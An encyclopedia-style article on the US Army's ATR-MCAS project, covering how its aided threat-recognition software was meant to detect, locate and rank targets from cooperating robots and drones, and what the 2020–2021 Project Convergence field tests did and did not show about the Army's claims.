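# The US Army's Aided Threat Recognition from Mobile Cooperative and Autonomous Sensors (ATR-MCAS)

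## What ATR-MCAS was and who built it

Aided Threat Recognition from Mobile Cooperative and Autonomous Sensors (ATR-MCAS) was a US Army research project to link sensors on air and ground vehicles and use machine learning to help soldiers find, classify and locate possible threats. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force led the project, working with Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) in Pittsburgh. The Army made the project public in early 2020, shortly after the team spent a week in January collecting images to train its software. FedScoop's *The Army working on a battlefield AI 'teammate' for soldiers* described the system as far from deployment.

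Few public sources mention the project by name, and most date from the first half of 2020. The name appears in a 24 January photo caption, *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield* (2020), on DVIDS, the military's image-sharing site. The fullest description is in the Army's own article of 5 February, *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield* (Ferraris, 2020), and the trade outlet MeriTalk repeated its main points. That spring, ExecutiveGov's *Army Tackles Project on Autonomous Threat Recognition Vehicles* relayed an interview with the task force's director, reporting that the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed the first network test until June and that a demonstration was planned for September. All of these accounts rely on what the task force said about its own work, so they are good evidence of what the Army wanted to build and who was building it, but weak evidence of how well any of it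 worked.

### Aided target recognition

ATR-MCAS is aided target recognition (AiTR) software, the Army's term for software that flags and labels possible targets in sensor data for a person to judge. "Aided threat recognition" is a slightly different name for the same function.

Without a system like ATR-MCAS, soldiers have to find threats themselves. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), an Army article about later work on small drones, describes soldiers watching video feeds by eye, searching large areas of terrain for long periods while the scene keeps changing. The work is tiring, and every extra drone adds another screen. The older alternative is to send scouts forward. Lt. Col. Chris Lowrance, the task force's autonomous systems lead, told FedScoop that ATR-MCAS would act as a "teammate", reduce soldiers' "cognitive load", and spare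 them some of the risk of scouting ahead.

The software's first job is to detect anything of interest in the scene and mark where it is in the image. Shephard Media's *Progressing an artificial advantage*, a sponsored explainer on military AI, describes a detection system as drawing a box around the object. Kimmons (2019), in *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems*, reported that Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley, the task force's director, compared the software to a phone camera that picks out the heads in a photo. The camera can do this without identifying the people.

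Classifying assigns the object in the box to a category, such as tank, truck or person. Identifying, in the usual military sense, names the particular type, such as a T-72 tank. Gen. John Murray, who commanded the task force's parent headquarters, used that Russian tank as his example when C4ISRNET covered the unit's work in June 2020. The particular type matters because both sides in a war may have tanks. Ferraris uses "identify" and "classify" side by side without defining either, so it is unclear from the article how specific ATR-MCAS's labels were supposed to be.

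Geolocating turns the box in the picture into a point on a map. To do this, the vehicle needs its own position, the direction the sensor is pointing and the distance to the object. Small errors grow with range. If the sensor's heading is off by one degree, an object a kilometre away is mapped about 17 metres from its true position.

None of these steps gives a certain result. Easley warned in Kimmons's report that people want a clear answer, while an AI system may be only 80 percent confident that it is looking at "Object X", and he said the Army would have to train operators to understand such results. This uncertainty is one practical reason for the word "aided". An aided system gives its label to a person, who decides how far to trust it, whereas an automatic system acts on the label itself.

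Fox News reported in September 2019 that the task force emphasized keeping a "human in the loop", and FedScoop wrote that people would keep full control over how they reacted to ATR-MCAS's alerts. The "autonomous" in the project's name describes the sensor vehicles, which were to navigate by themselves. By contrast, Breaking Defense noted in October 2019 that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defenses have for decades been allowed to fire by themselves on unmanned targets such as drones and missiles.

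Slides from the Army AI Task Force (2020), dated eight months after Ferraris's article, use the name "Automated Threat Recognition" for this line of work, instead of "Aided". They still include easing the load on soldiers as part of its purpose, so the change in wording does not necessarily mean the plan changed.

Neither Ferraris nor FedScoop discusses a limit of this kind of human control. A soldier can reject a false alarm (a detection where there is no target) because it appears on the screen, but the software gives no alert for a tank it misses. The soldier would catch that tank only by watching the raw video. FedScoop mentions this as one way to use the system, but the software was supposed to take over that chore.

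### The AI Task Force

The task force dates from 2 October 2018. Army Secretary Mark Esper signed the directive that set it up, according to Inside Defense. Some Army pages, including a U.S. Army (2020) overview of the service's AI efforts, instead give February 2019, the month of the activation ceremony. NREC hosted the ceremony on 1 February, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019). The unit answered to Army Futures Command, which the Army had created in 2018 to run its modernization. The Army's AI Integration Center later carried on the task force's work.

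The task force was tiny, with half of its planned staff of about 16 in March 2019. Easley had an office near the Pentagon, while his deputy, Col. Doug Matty, ran the operational side from NREC. Sheftick (2019), in *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, counted five officers and two Army employees there that October. In June 2020, C4ISRNET reported Murray as saying that the task force had fewer than 15 people and would receive its first appropriated funds from Congress in fiscal 2021. The small staff and lack of its own appropriation when ATR-MCAS began help explain why the task force relied so heavily on a university that already had robots.

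The unit's duties also went well beyond any single system. Its slides list surveying the Army's existing machine learning projects, finding ways to scale them up, reviewing policies that stood in the way of deployment, setting up a test bed and planning for AI talent. For its early results it picked four applications:

- intelligence support for long-range artillery and missiles
- predicting when equipment will need maintenance
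- managing personnel and assignments
- threat recognition for the Next Generation Combat Vehicle, the Army's program for new armored vehicles, some of them robotic

ATR-MCAS almost certainly belongs to the last of these, whose aim, according to the slides, was to add threat detection to autonomous driving. In September 2019 Matty said in Fox News' *Warrior Maven Interview* that the task force was working on how robotic and manned vehicles share information, and that it expected to have an integrated threat recognition sensor package around January. The ATR-MCAS team took its equipment into the field in January. Matty did not use the project's name, so the connection is an inference, but the office, the function and the month all match.

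The artillery application was separate from ATR-MCAS, though the two are easily confused because both involved finding tanks. In early 2019 the task force was testing an algorithm that searched imagery for military objects. By October, Breaking Defense reported, an Army acquisition office had decided to try that software, and the Army planned to demonstrate it in the Defender 20 exercise in Europe. The software worked on surveillance imagery from a wide range of sources, and its main advantage was that it searched the imagery faster than a human analyst. ATR-MCAS had to work from its own moving vehicles, close to the soldiers who needed the results, so the acquisition office's interest in the imagery software is weak evidence about ATR-MCAS.

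The task force's leaders saw cooperation between machines as the hard part. In the interview that ExecutiveGov relayed, Easley described the key research problem as getting autonomous systems to create a common operating picture, a shared map display of what all the connected sensors and units have reported. Murray spoke in very similar terms that June, explaining that the goal was to get flying drones and autonomous ground vehicles "talking to each other", according to FedScoop's *Army working to team up its autonomous systems across domains with AI*. Neither that article nor C4ISRNET's account of the same event mentions ATR-MCAS, though nothing else in the task force's known portfolio seems to fit his description.

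### The partners

NREC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, is the only outside organization that the Army named as a member of the project team. Its engineers built their first fully autonomous prototype in 2004. By 2019 they were already putting 360-degree cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, on robots. Matty told Sheftick that the task force could move so fast on a new sensor package for automated recognition because NREC had "already solved those problems". Carnegie Mellon's leaders made a similar case to The Washington Times (2019), pointing to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment on site.

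Ferraris shows NREC staff setting up equipment for the January data collection, but neither that article nor FedScoop's states who wrote the recognition software or who supplied the vehicles. Carnegie Mellon was also the hub of a wider academic network, and nine universities had formal agreements with the task force by October 2019. FedScoop mentions "academic partners" but names only Carnegie Mellon.

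The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Defense Department founded in June 2018 to coordinate AI work across the services, was less directly involved. Lowrance told FedScoop that the task force had collaborated with the JAIC on "similar problem sets", which could mean anything from sharing data to meeting regularly. The task force's charter required it to support the JAIC, so some contact was expected. A JAIC spokesman who praised ATR-MCAS credited the Army's task force and did not claim that the JAIC had contributed.

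None of the accounts that discuss ATR-MCAS by name, from Ferraris, FedScoop, MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov, mentions the C5ISR Center, the Army's research center for command, communications, computing, cyber, intelligence and sensors. The center would have been a natural partner, since it develops much of the Army's AiTR. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project* describes it as one of the first organizations to develop and field AiTR software, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

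The nearest thing to a link is a 2019 Fox News interview in which Matty said the task force was looking at how to tap into an AI hub that included the Combat Capabilities Development Command, the C5ISR Center's parent organization. He was talking about the task force in general, and the command had several research centers. A later budget line for research on "multiple cooperative autonomous sensors" does not settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, HigherGov's summary of that line, lists only Army Futures Command as the performer, and both the task force and the center belonged to that command.

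The C5ISR Center had related projects of its own. It had been working with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA since 2019 on autonomy for small drones, according to Lafontaine. One week after Ferraris's article appeared, the U.S. Army's *Army connects mission command, robotics for enhanced battlefield situational awareness* (2020) described the center's efforts to connect robots to command software to improve the common operating picture. That sounds a lot like ATR-MCAS, but similar aims and timing don't establish a partnership, and no public evidence shows that the center had a role in the project. It may still have lent people, data or advice without any written record.

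### The missions

Lowrance's main claim for ATR-MCAS was breadth. Other autonomous systems, he said in the Army's article, served specific uses, and this one would not be limited in that way. Ferraris names five missions but does not explain them. In ordinary military usage they come to this:

- Area reconnaissance: the vehicles move through an area of operations and report what is there.
- Route reconnaissance: they do the same along a road and the ground that overlooks it. Obstacles matter here as much as enemies do, and Ferraris includes obstacles among the things the system was to locate.
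- Screening: they spread out along the front or flank of a larger force and give it early warning of an approaching enemy.
- Surveillance from a fixed position: they stay put and watch over an area that friendly troops are defending.
- Verification of high-value targets: they check whether an object that somebody already suspects of being, say, a missile launcher really is one.

These jobs place different demands on the software. Movement stands out against the stable background in a parked camera's view, but everything shifts in the view from a moving vehicle. A screen fails if the enemy passes unnoticed, so it makes sense to accept some false alarms to reduce misses. Avoiding false identifications matters more in verification because a wrong label could send a strike against the wrong object, and the label must be more specific than "vehicle" to be useful. A system that handled all five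 jobs would need either very robust recognition models or settings that soldiers could adjust for each mission. Ferraris writes that the design could adapt to "multiple performance standards" but gives no figures for them, such as a detection range, an acceptable false-alarm rate or a time limit for raising an alert.

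## How the system was meant to turn sensor data into a ranked list of threats

From 13 to 17 January 2020, the AI Task Force and NREC collected images for ATR-MCAS at Fort Hunter Liggett, an Army training base in California. According to Ferraris, the plan was to label the objects in these images by specific type and use the labeled images to train the system's recognition model. Lowrance told FedScoop that the Army would eventually run the algorithms on battlefield data as well. Neither article gives the number of images or the kinds of objects in them.

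The articles also leave out the list of sensors, the design of the recognition model and its accuracy. Some of this is probably in a later NREC paper, *UGV-UAV Object Geolocation in Unstructured Environments* (Guttendorf, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022), which describes an Army-funded team of ground robots and drones that detect objects, work out where they are and put them on a shared map. The paper never uses the name ATR-MCAS, but the people overlap. A photo caption in WorkScoop's *The Army is working on a battlefield AI 'teammate' for soldiers* names NREC's David Hedger, Anne Harris and Dave Guttendorf at Fort Hunter Liggett. The paper lists David Guttendorf and an Anne Harris Heckman as authors, and its acknowledgments include a David Hedger. The two systems also do nearly the same job, so they are probably the same system or two stages of it. The paper may still describe equipment that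 the team did not have in January 2020. A manuscript existed by November 2020, when Ghods, Durkin and Schneider cited it in *Multi-Agent Active Search using Realistic Depth-Aware Noise Model*.

### Learning from labeled images

A person labels an image by drawing a box around each object and naming it. During training, the model produces boxes and names for the same image, and a program measures how much they differ from the person's. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model can usually label new images that resemble the ones it trained on. Developers check this with images they kept out of training.

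For the NREC robots, staff first cut the field recordings into usable segments. Annotators labeled these in an online tool, a second person checked the labels, and a program divided the segments into training and test sets. Keeping each segment whole matters because consecutive video frames are almost identical, and a model tested on near-copies of its training images would seem more accurate than it is. If all the segments come from one site, though, the test is still a poor measure of how the model will perform elsewhere.

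A model learns whatever separates the labels in its training images, which may not be the object itself. If most of the trucks stand on gravel and most of the people on grass, the model learns to treat gravel as evidence of a truck. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect in radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network was right 96.8% of the time on scenes it had trained on and 22.8% of the time on new ones. When Shaya trained and tested it with most of the background blanked out, its accuracy on new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading it. Accuracy also depended on viewing angle, averaging 57% when the nearest training images came from an angle 15 degrees steeper or shallower and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. Radar images look very different from camera pictures, so these percentages do not carry over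 to ATR-MCAS, but the same underlying problem applies, especially because its ground robots see a truck's side while its drones see the roof.

Objects missing from the training data cause a different failure. A standard classifier can assign only the labels it was trained on. In their tests, the NREC robots looked for people, pickup trucks and E-Gators (small utility vehicles). A classifier with only those three labels would either miss a tank or mislabel it.

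Five days of footage from one base shows only that week's weather. Snow covers part of a vehicle's outline and rain lowers the contrast, so a model trained without such examples may not recognize a truck in those conditions. More footage from the same place doesn't help much. For example, *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a military recognition dataset in which each video has 1,800 frames, but the vehicles drive in rough circles against similar backgrounds.

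NREC gathered its own images because the much larger public collections of civilian photos looked too different from its off-road sites. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) later supported that choice. It tested standard detectors on military footage with snow, rain and partly hidden vehicles, using average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the strongest detector's score on aerial footage from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered its score on ground footage from 29.7 to 21.9. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so location may explain part of the difference.

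### From camera to label

If a ground robot spotted a pickup truck half-hidden at the edge of a wood 300 metres away, the sighting would pass through seven steps. The Army outlined all seven, and the paper on the NREC robots adds detail on five.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light and heat from the scene | Images with exact times | NREC robots |
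| Classification | Images | Boxes with labels and confidence scores | NREC robots |
| Geolocation | A box, the distance and the vehicle's own position and heading | A point on the map | NREC robots |
| Mobile ad hoc network | A short report | The same report on other machines | NREC robots, briefly |
| Data mediation | Reports in different formats | Reports each receiver can read | Army outline only |
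| Common operating picture | Reports from all vehicles | One shared map | NREC robots |
| Decision support | The contents of the map | A suggested order of threats | Army outline only |

The Army described using sensors and imagery, and possibly adding radar. Each NREC ground robot carried five side-by-side camera modules that together covered slightly more than 180 degrees. Each module had a color camera, a thermal camera and two near-infrared cameras. The robot also had a camera with a narrower field of view that could turn toward a possible detection for a closer look. The drones carried one color camera and one near-infrared camera.

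Air and ground vehicles make up for each other's weaknesses. *Cooperative air and ground surveillance* (Grocholsky, Keller and colleagues, 2006) explains that drones can search large areas but locate ground targets less accurately, while ground vehicles locate targets well but move slowly and cannot see through buildings. In this example, a drone over the wood might miss the truck under the branches and a ground robot might miss it behind a rise, and if no camera sees it, no later step can detect it.

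The vehicle then classifies the images on board. This is edge computing, which means processing data on or near the device that collects it instead of in a distant data center. FedScoop links this approach to the need to classify fast-moving objects quickly. It also reduces the amount of data sent by radio. The cameras on an NREC ground robot produced about 728 million pixels a second. At one byte per pixel, that is nearly 6 gigabits a second, far too much for several vehicles to send over a battlefield radio network. A military unit also cannot count on having a connection. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) lists denied connectivity and no guaranteed access to central computing among the conditions defense systems face.

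Onboard computing adds weight and uses power. The ground robots needed four computers and a gasoline generator. The drones could lift only one small computer, so they ran a less demanding recognition model, and a drone's label for the truck may therefore be less reliable than a ground robot's.

Guttendorf and colleagues adapted YOLOv3, a widely used neural network that finds objects in one pass over the picture and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. In field tests, the ground robots' detector worked on pictures at about half the cameras' full width and height, which left a distant truck with about a quarter of its pixels. The detector used only color images at that stage, so it would have had little usable input at night, even if the thermal cameras showed a warm engine clearly.

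Developers must also choose how confident the model has to be before it reports an object. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more objects. Distance makes the choice harder because confidence can fall as objects get farther away, as Ghods and colleagues found when they ran YOLOv3 on about 100 simulated images.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because almost everything it scans is harmless. Suppose, using made-up numbers that don't describe ATR-MCAS, that the cameras supply 10,000 image regions and 10 contain targets. If the detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other regions, it reports 9 real targets and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

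Now suppose that the system reports a target only when a second sensor agrees, and that this sensor has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. The second sensor repeats about one of the 100 false alarms (1%) and confirms, on average, 8.1 of the 9 real targets (90%). About 89% of the reports are now right, but the system finds only 81% of the targets instead of 90%.

This large improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. Two models trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so if one mistakes a rock for a truck, the other may well do the same. If the second sensor repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 10 remain, and the share of correct reports drops from 89% to about 45%. Different initial training may not solve this. Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with one first trained on about 180,000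 radar images, then trained both further on the same vehicle images. With the vehicle blanked out, they still identified its type correctly 63% and 67% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Both were clearly relying on the background, though Shaya did not count how often they erred on the same image.

A thermal camera would check a color camera's detections better than a second color camera would, because it measures heat rather than visible light. The NREC robots instead required repeated sightings. By default, the software accepted an object only after it matched at least three detections, with no gap longer than 30 seconds. This removes brief false detections, but if the detector misidentifies a rock once, it will probably do so again from the same spot. Moving the robot helps more. In a simulation by Ghods and colleagues, robots ruled out several false alarms by approaching doubtful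 objects.

### Putting the truck on the map

To place the truck, a ground robot needs to know how far away it is. The NREC robots compared the pictures from two near-infrared cameras mounted 20 centimetres apart. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same place. The relation is

distance = focal length × camera separation ÷ shift,

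with the focal length and the shift both in pixels. The cameras' published resolution and field of view imply a focal length of about 4,600 pixels. At 300 metres the truck therefore shifts by only about 3 pixels, and an error of half a pixel changes the calculated distance by roughly 50 metres. At 150 metres the same error costs about 12 metres.

The software estimated the truck's distance as the median distance of the points inside its box. If the truck was half hidden, many of those points may belong to the branches in front of it. When there were too few points, or the object was too far away for this method, the software used a preset distance.

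An error in the vehicle's heading shifts the object's estimated position sideways, by about 35 metres at two kilometres if the error is one degree. Small drones are especially prone to this. *Representing Substantial Heading Uncertainty for Accurate Geolocation by Small UAVs* identifies heading as often the main source of their location errors. In the NREC tests, corrected GPS gave the ground robots their own position to within centimetres, but they would lose that accuracy if an enemy jammed GPS.

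These errors can make the network count one object twice. Suppose two vehicles report a truck two kilometres from each of them, and one vehicle has a heading error of one degree. The two reported positions will be about 35 metres apart. If the software merges only reports within 20 metres of each other, the map will show two trucks. Raising the limit to 50 metres fixes that case but could merge two real trucks parked close together. *Multi-Agent Active Search using Detection and Location Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Ghods and Schneider, 2022) describes the same problem with robots whose views overlap. Double counting also weakens the cross-check between sensors, since two reports can confirm each other only if the software recognizes that they concern the same object.

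Guttendorf and colleagues gave each sighting an area of uncertainty, stretched along the line of sight because the robots measured an object's direction more accurately than its distance. The software then merged new sightings with earlier ones that matched. It treated objects as stationary, so a moving truck could leave a trail of separate entries. The merging ran only on the ground robots, and their paper describes no further step for combining sightings from different robots.

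### Sharing the report

The robot now has a short report to send, which identifies a truck and gives its position. Ferraris writes that basic information about threats would reach soldiers through a mobile ad hoc network, a radio network that moving vehicles and soldiers form without fixed towers. Each radio in such a network can typically relay messages for the others, so a robot behind a hill may reach a soldier through a drone. The NREC robots sent object positions and small pictures of each detection, which use much less network capacity than video.

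Hills, distance and jamming can still block or delay reports. A late report may be worse than none if the soldier takes it as current, since a truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 600 metres in a minute. Ghods and colleagues, who cite the NREC robots as a real team with unreliable communication, designed their search method so that each robot acts on the messages it has received and never waits for more. The drawback is that two robots may have different information about the same area.

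The machines on the network may also record the same truck in different ways. One might give its position in degrees and label it a "pickup", while another uses a grid in metres and the label "light vehicle". Ferraris writes that ATR-MCAS would use data mediation, which means translating between the systems' formats, instead of the usual fixed standard that every system must adopt. In principle, the Army could then add a sensor by writing one translator, without changing the systems already on the network. That would be consistent with Lowrance's claim to FedScoop that the system could cope with changes in its sensors.

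The Army did not publish the formats or the translation software. Within a single NREC robot, a translator passed messages between NREC's own software and the Robot Operating System, a common set of robotics tools. Translating between whole Army systems is harder, and errors are easy to overlook. If a translator drops the confidence score, for example, the soldier sees "truck" instead of "possibly a truck" and cannot tell that anything is missing.

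### What the soldier sees

The common operating picture combined the reports. For the NREC robots, this was a tablet map in the Android Team Awareness Kit, an existing app with military and civilian uses. One operator could use it to direct two ground robots and two drones. The robots' software discarded doubtful detections and sent only high-confidence ones to the map.

Lowrance described two displays to FedScoop. One shows only the types of object a soldier selects, so a tank driver could set a laptop to show only images of enemy tanks. This gives soldiers less to look through, but if the software mislabels a tank as a truck, the filter hides it. The other display is live video with objects highlighted and labeled, where a soldier can spot a wrong label or an unmarked vehicle. Live video needs far more radio capacity than the basic reports in the Army's account, so it would probably work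 best inside the vehicle carrying the camera, or for one camera at a time.

In the last step, what Ferraris calls an "AI-enabled decision support agent" would use the common operating picture to make recommendations, such as which threats to deal with first. The Army published no rule for the ranking, and Guttendorf and colleagues describe no ranking of threats. FedScoop reported that the algorithms mainly classified images in early 2020, so the agent may have been little more than a plan.

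A simple ranking method could multiply the probability that a label is right by a score for how dangerous the object would be. Suppose the system detects a possible tank with 40% confidence and a danger score of 10, and a truck with 95% confidence and a danger score of 2. The tank gets 4.0 and the truck 1.9, so the tank ranks first even though it is probably something else. That may be the right order for a unit that could lose vehicles to a tank. A unit looking for a particular truck would want a different order, so the agent would also have to know the mission. Earlier mistakes could also distort the ranking, since a truck counted twice might look like the start of a convoy.

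Soldiers would need to see why an object ranks where it does. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sketches a submarine display for a similar problem. In its example, the software cannot classify a fishing boat as military or civilian because the boat's harpoon has raised the software's confidence in the military label. The screen warns the operator that confidence is low and highlights the harpoon, so the operator can see the mistake. Neither Ferraris nor FedScoop mentions a warning of this kind for ATR-MCAS. Even with such warnings, a soldier with time to check only the first few entries would not get to a real threat that the agent had ranked twentieth.

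## What field tests showed about the Army's claims

According to FedScoop and Ferraris, Lowrance and the Army claimed in early 2020 that ATR-MCAS would reduce soldiers' cognitive load, speed up their decisions, keep them out of danger, serve many kinds of mission and leave people in full control of the response. These were all predictions, since the team had only just started collecting training images.

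The best available test came at Project Convergence, an Army Futures Command experiment in connecting sensors, software and weapons that separate teams had built. It ran from 11 August to 18 September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and live demonstrations for senior leaders followed on 21 and 23 September.

### Whether ATR-MCAS was at Yuma

Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who directed the Project Convergence exercise, said he had challenged the AI Task Force eight months earlier to produce a robot that could find targets and move around without lidar (Freedberg, *Army Robots Hunt Tanks in Project Convergence*, Breaking Defense, 2020). An enemy can detect lidar's laser light, so the robots had to rely on cameras.

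The ATR-MCAS team was collecting images at Fort Hunter Liggett in January, and the task force had planned to demonstrate the system in September, the month it was at Yuma. Lowrance, who had spoken for ATR-MCAS, also spoke for the task force there. He told the U.S. Army's writer that the systems would pinpoint the enemy "ahead of the troops". According to the article, the task force's goal was a team of air and land systems that communicate with each other and then report to soldiers. A photo by Cuebas Fantauzzi (2020) shows a Carnegie Mellon robotics engineer at Yuma entering data into the control system of an autonomous ground vehicle.

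No known account of the Yuma exercise uses the name ATR-MCAS, so the link is inferred from the shared task force, university and dates. Carnegie Mellon also had a broader reason to be there. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* reports that it had won a five-year contract that spring for research on algorithms and autonomy. *Aided Target Recognition from Mobile Cooperative and Autonomous Sensors*, a short web note by dotterrer, an engineer who worked on the project, confirms NREC's role and calls some early coverage "poor", but does not mention Yuma or any results. The robots probably ran ATR-MCAS software or something derived from it, but how much of the planned system they carried is unknown.

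### Project Convergence 2020

Two small Army robots called Origin took turns advancing across the desert. One stopped in a safe place and sent up a tethered drone to look over the next ridge while the other drove ahead. At a mock town, one robot stayed back to relay communications. The other drove in, spotted "enemy" forces and opened fire after a person approved. Its recognition software then identified a T-72 tank beyond the range of the robot's weapons, so the robot sent the targeting data over the network and, again with a person's approval, called in artillery.

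Coffman told Freedberg that the Army had collected more than 3.5 million images and had people label each vehicle by type, such as T-72 or BMP, a Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicle. Those labels are more specific than anything the Army had promised for ATR-MCAS. The trained software was small enough to run on the robot, which could then send reports as short as "a tweet". Onboard recognition, geolocation and short radio reports, which are three steps of the ATR-MCAS design, therefore worked together in the field at least once.

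Aviation Week and C4ISRNET reported that other recognition programs also ran at Yuma. The first two rows of this table describe the closest matches to ATR-MCAS's ground vehicles and small drones.

| Recognition software | Where it ran | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Aided target recognition | Origin ground robots | Identified a T-72 |
| Aided target recognition, abbreviated AiDTR | A small drone called Tarot | Detected infantry fighting vehicles |
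| Dead Center | A Gray Eagle drone and a helicopter standing in for a planned scout aircraft | Located an armored command vehicle, among other targets |
| Project Maven software | The same type of drone, alongside Dead Center | Let the Army compare the two programs |
| Prometheus | A ground station in Washington state | Found targets in satellite images |

A separate program called Firestorm recommended which weapon should fire at each target. Army engineers in New Jersey had been developing it for a couple of years, so it was not a product of ATR-MCAS.

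Some engagements failed. In one, a Gray Eagle passed target data to another, but the communication link dropped and the second drone did not hit the target. Roque (2020), who watched the 23 September demonstration for Janes, reported multiple misfires and questions at the base about whether the network had caused them. Coffman conceded that the network was "not going to be sufficient to scale" (Lacdan, 2020, *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*). Gen. James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, explained in AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army’s Future* that the Army had designed it for a brigade, without Yuma's long ranges or limited bandwidth in mind. ATR-MCAS would have faced the same problem, because its robots would be of little use to soldiers if they could recognize a tank but not report it.

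The successes are also weaker evidence than they look. According to Murray and Hagner's *Project Convergence* (2021), engineers revised the code every night, so they could tune it to the test site and the vehicles there. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* described a format of two sensors, two weapons and two targets for the September demonstrations. A detector that finds only half of all targets would still find both in about one run in four.

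### Why Coffman called the software "brittle"

Coffman told Freedberg that the robots' computer vision was "nascent, but it is working". In Aviation Week he was blunter: "Aided target recognition, it's brittle." Brittle software works in familiar conditions and fails when they change. Coffman said the Army needed more "sets", presumably of training data, and had to make recognition work on the move over rough terrain, with systems to keep the sensors steady. (AFCEA applied the verdict to "air defense artillery" target recognition, almost certainly a mistake for "aided".)

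Whether the 3.5 million labeled images were varied enough is unknown, because Coffman did not give a breakdown by place, season or vehicle.

Rough ground blurs the pictures. On the NREC robots' cameras, a truck two metres tall would be about 31 pixels high at 300 metres. If the robot pitches at 10 degrees a second during a five-millisecond exposure, the picture smears by about 4 pixels, or 13% of the truck's height. A model trained on sharp pictures may not recognize the blurred truck.

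Aviation Week introduced Coffman's remark with a video feed in which a target was still standing after a weapon fired. The weapon could have missed even if the software had labeled the target correctly, so the miss alone does not show that recognition failed.

### Project Convergence 2021

The Army held a much larger exercise in Arizona and New Mexico in autumn 2021. *AI-enabled ground combat vehicles demonstrate agility and synergy at PC21* (Thompson, 2021) describes an "aided threat recognition system" that scanned for enemy targets using a new infrared sensor and sent images to a command center, where people decided what to do. Heat images could help with a weakness of the NREC robots, whose detector had used only color pictures. The AI Integration Center took part, along with the C5ISR Center and other Army laboratories, but Thompson does not name the system's developer. The system plausibly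 grew out of ATR-MCAS, but this is unconfirmed.

The "cooperative" part of the idea had advanced. Breaking Defense's *Robotic vehicles, drones coordinate recon at Army's Project Convergence 21* describes four quadcopters and four robotic vehicles searching the ground together. In 2020 the Army had given its autonomous vehicles a list of points to drive to, but this time it gave them an area and they worked out how to search it. If one sensor reported a tank, another could look from the air or from a different angle. The article does not report how often the sensors disagreed, so it is unclear how many false alarms these checks removed. The Army had not yet tested these abilities at night, and it was still struggling with off-road driving without lidar.

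More than 300 analysts and data collectors worked on the 2021 exercise. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis, described planning the measurements in advance at a public event recorded in CSIS's *Project Convergence*. The data could come from system logs and from observers watching how soldiers used the technology. The Army may therefore have some of the numbers needed to judge its claims, but it does not appear to have published a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a measurement of soldiers' workload from either year.

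### Workload, speed, danger and range of uses

The best evidence on workload is a statement by Matty, by then the task force's director, in Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence* (2021). He said that "our ATR effort", which the outlet spelled out as Aided Threat Recognition, had "accelerated the mission". He also said the software spared the user "a bunch of false detections" and sent only the most important information instead of all the video. This may be the closest thing to a public result for ATR-MCAS, but Matty didn't say how many false detections the software avoided or how many real targets it hid, so nobody outside the Army can tell whether the filtering helped.

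The task force planned to filter more heavily in 2021. The machines would share many possible contacts among themselves, then select which ones to show a person, partly by how surprising they were. Information theory measures surprise as the negative base-2 logarithm of an event's probability, so an event with a one-in-two chance carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10 bits. In the outlet's example, a possible enemy commando team near headquarters deserves attention even if the evidence is ambiguous. But alarms about rare things are more often false, so favoring surprise could put some of the false alarms back on the screen.

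Some of the work also moved to software engineers, who updated algorithms on site at Yuma in 105°F (41°C) heat. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy told reporters that the service would have to produce "hundreds" of these engineers. A fair measure of workload would include the people who keep the system running.

The Army published numbers only for its claim about speed. Officials told C4ISRNET that the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to fire had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the network. The U.S. Army gave 32 seconds for Firestorm, and Murray and Hagner gave less than 30, compared with the usual 10 to 20 minutes. Lt. Gen. James Richardson told the CSIS audience that the average at the Army's National Training Center was about 14 minutes, but he was counting from seeing a target to putting rounds on it. In one engagement at Yuma, the target was 40 kilometres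 away. To reach it within 20 seconds, a shell would have to average two kilometres a second, far faster than a howitzer can fire it. The 20-second figure therefore cannot include the shell's flight and is not directly comparable with Richardson's 14 minutes.

These times also cover the whole chain. Much of the time saved came from Firestorm, which replaced phone calls between operators with a few clicks. The Army did not publish how much time the recognition software saved. The figures support the claim that a networked system can speed up decisions, but they are weak evidence that ATR-MCAS sped them up.

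The exercises more clearly supported the claim about reducing danger to soldiers. Robots went ahead of people at Yuma in 2020 and again in 2021, and their cameras gave away their position less than lidar would have. Whether soldiers would be safer in combat depends on what the robots miss. If a robot overlooks a tank, the troops behind the robot may advance more confidently than they would have without it.

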